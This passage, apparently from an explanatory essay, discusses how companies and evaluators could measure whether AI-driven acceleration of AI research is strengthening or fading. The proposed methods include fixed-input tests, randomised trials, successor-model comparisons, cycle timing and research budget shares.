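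Measured AI growth curves have alternative explanations of this kind. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that one strong result on long tasks might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that a company couldn't repeat. He also suggests that Anthropic's fast revenue growth may slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI. Moving a company's budget into a new kind of training is also a one-time change. *METR Time Horizons* expects the recent rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can do to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of compute.

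Steady growth in the index is no more conclusive. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency twofold, the index rises about 15 points a year. If AI then raises efficiency growth to fivefold while a chip shortage cuts compute growth to twofold, the index still rises about 15 points a year. Steady progress at the frontier is therefore weak evidence against a strengthening feedback loop, though sceptics can fairly say that nobody has shown such an offset occurring.

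METR has also looked for acceleration in public records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security. Discoveries are a more direct measure of research output than lines of code, but adding researchers or computing also increases the number of discoveries.

Such data are even less useful for predicting a singularity. Ord shows that measurements of growth over a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude one, because it depends on the lengths and gains of all the cycles still to come. Researchers can hope to learn whether the loop is above the threshold now and which way it is moving. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, warns that even this may give little notice, since an explosion could be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

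### Holding inputs fixed

The most direct test would be to hold a research group's staff, chips and budget fixed and measure whether its progress speeds up as its AI improves. In a strong loop, the percentage growth rate of efficiency rises with each doubling, while in a fading loop it falls even though AI is doing more of the work. After three doublings, that rate would be 1.5 times its starting value if the growth exponent p is 1.2, but only two-thirds of it if p is 0.8. Three doublings might take a year or two, so the test could be fairly short.

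The group would have to use only AI that its own discoveries had improved. If it received new models from the rest of the company, the result would partly reflect the company's growing budget. This requirement makes the test expensive at large scale, where only AI companies could run it. Universities and evaluators could run it on small models, but they might miss improvements that work only at large scale.

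In a cheaper version of this experiment, a company would retrain a model every few months with the same compute and the latest methods. The results would show how fast efficiency is growing, which outsiders now have to estimate even though data on training compute has been poor since 2024. But the company would still be using more staff and chips each year to develop those methods, so it would also have to publish how fast those inputs grew.

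### Randomising AI and compute

*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* recommends that companies measure staff productivity with randomised trials as well as surveys. One useful trial would randomly assign similar teams one of two models, say five points apart on the Epoch index. If the loop is at the threshold, teams with the better model should make research progress about 2.2 times as fast as the others. If each point raises research speed by 9 per cent, they should be about 1.5 times as fast. A trial could detect that difference, as long as it counted useful discoveries rather than code.

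Another trial would vary the number of AI agents and the amount of compute for experiments. In a strong loop, extra agents would keep speeding up research with the same compute, whereas in a fading loop they would soon stop helping unless compute rose too. Cunningham and colleagues propose such a trial and, as a cheap substitute, a survey asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

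The survey is unlikely to work, because doubling labour is too small a change. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important. Doubling labour alone then makes research 1.41 times as fast if the two are fairly good substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 1) and 1.33 times as fast if they are poor ones (an elasticity of 0.5), a difference no manager could detect. With ten times the labour, research would be 3.2 or 1.8 times as fast. A trial should therefore give some teams at least ten times as many agents as others, which is far easier with AI than with people. Companies would have to supply the teams and the chips, but an outside evaluator could choose the groups and publish the results.

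### What one generation passes to the next

Burtsev argues that the best sign of a self-amplifying loop is that each gain in research ability becomes more effective at producing the next. To test this, a company could have two successive models each develop a line of small successors, with the same chips, time and human help. The newer model's lead would grow with each generation if the loop is strong, for example from 10 per cent to 11 and then 12.1, and shrink if the loop is fading, perhaps from 10 per cent to 7 and then 4.9.

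Measuring successor models matters because many discoveries never reach them. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. Claude would get nearly full marks for this work on a test of research skill, although the work may have done little to improve the next Claude.

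Small experiments on inheritance already exist. 虎嗅网 describes a method called Self-Rewriting, in which a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own parameters and improved in eight rounds, gaining a total of 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar mathematics problems. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. The eight rounds show that gains can accumulate, but a loop whose gains shrink each round would also produce this result. The size of each round's gain would be more informative than the total. The cost of checking the gains would be too, since checking made up 75 to 94 per cent of the expense in another study that the survey covers.

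Academic groups can publish results like these for small models. For the largest models, a company would have to keep older versions running and report how much each contributed to its successor.

### Timing the cycle

Companies could also record when they find an improvement, when it enters a training run and when their researchers start using the resulting model. If the loop is strong and will keep accelerating for a long time, the time from discovery to use should keep shrinking as AI gets better, or each cycle should bring a larger gain. If the loop is fading, that time may stop shrinking because AI can't speed up some step, such as human review or a long training run, while the gains get smaller.

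Cycle times mean little without the gain per cycle. If a company cuts its cycle from six months to three, but the gain per cycle drops from 20 per cent to 8, its yearly growth falls from 44 per cent to 36. Outsiders can see release dates, but these also depend on marketing and safety testing, and only the companies have the internal dates.

### Following the money

The last useful measurement is how each company divides its research spending between people, experiments, data and running AI researchers. If a company spends its budget efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals its elasticity, which is the percentage increase in research effort from one per cent more of that input. If such a company spends a fifth of its research budget on running AI researchers, one per cent more AI labour would increase its research effort by about 0.2 per cent.

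Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that one more point on the Epoch index is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers of the old quality. At 30 per cent, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI before a one-point gain was worth 15 per cent more research effort. At 15 per cent, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. So if the loop is strong, the share spent on running AI should climb to half or more and stay there. If the loop is fading, that share should level off, or fall as AI gets cheaper, while scarce inputs such as experiments take most of the money.

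Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share. OpenAI has not published the starting point for its 100-fold rise, which could be from 0.01 to 1 per cent of research compute or from 0.5 to 50. Its November update adds that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at customer prices, and that the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, but nobody can convert that into a share without knowing the cost of salaries and experiments.

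Stock-market filings may eventually reveal total research spending at some companies, but probably not the full breakdown. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that OpenAI says the law should require AI companies to track and report signs of recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic plans to publish its own measurements regularly. Neither company has yet released its research spending by input. Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's report because it might have helped competitors copy its techniques, but a budget share or a cycle time reveals much less than a training method.
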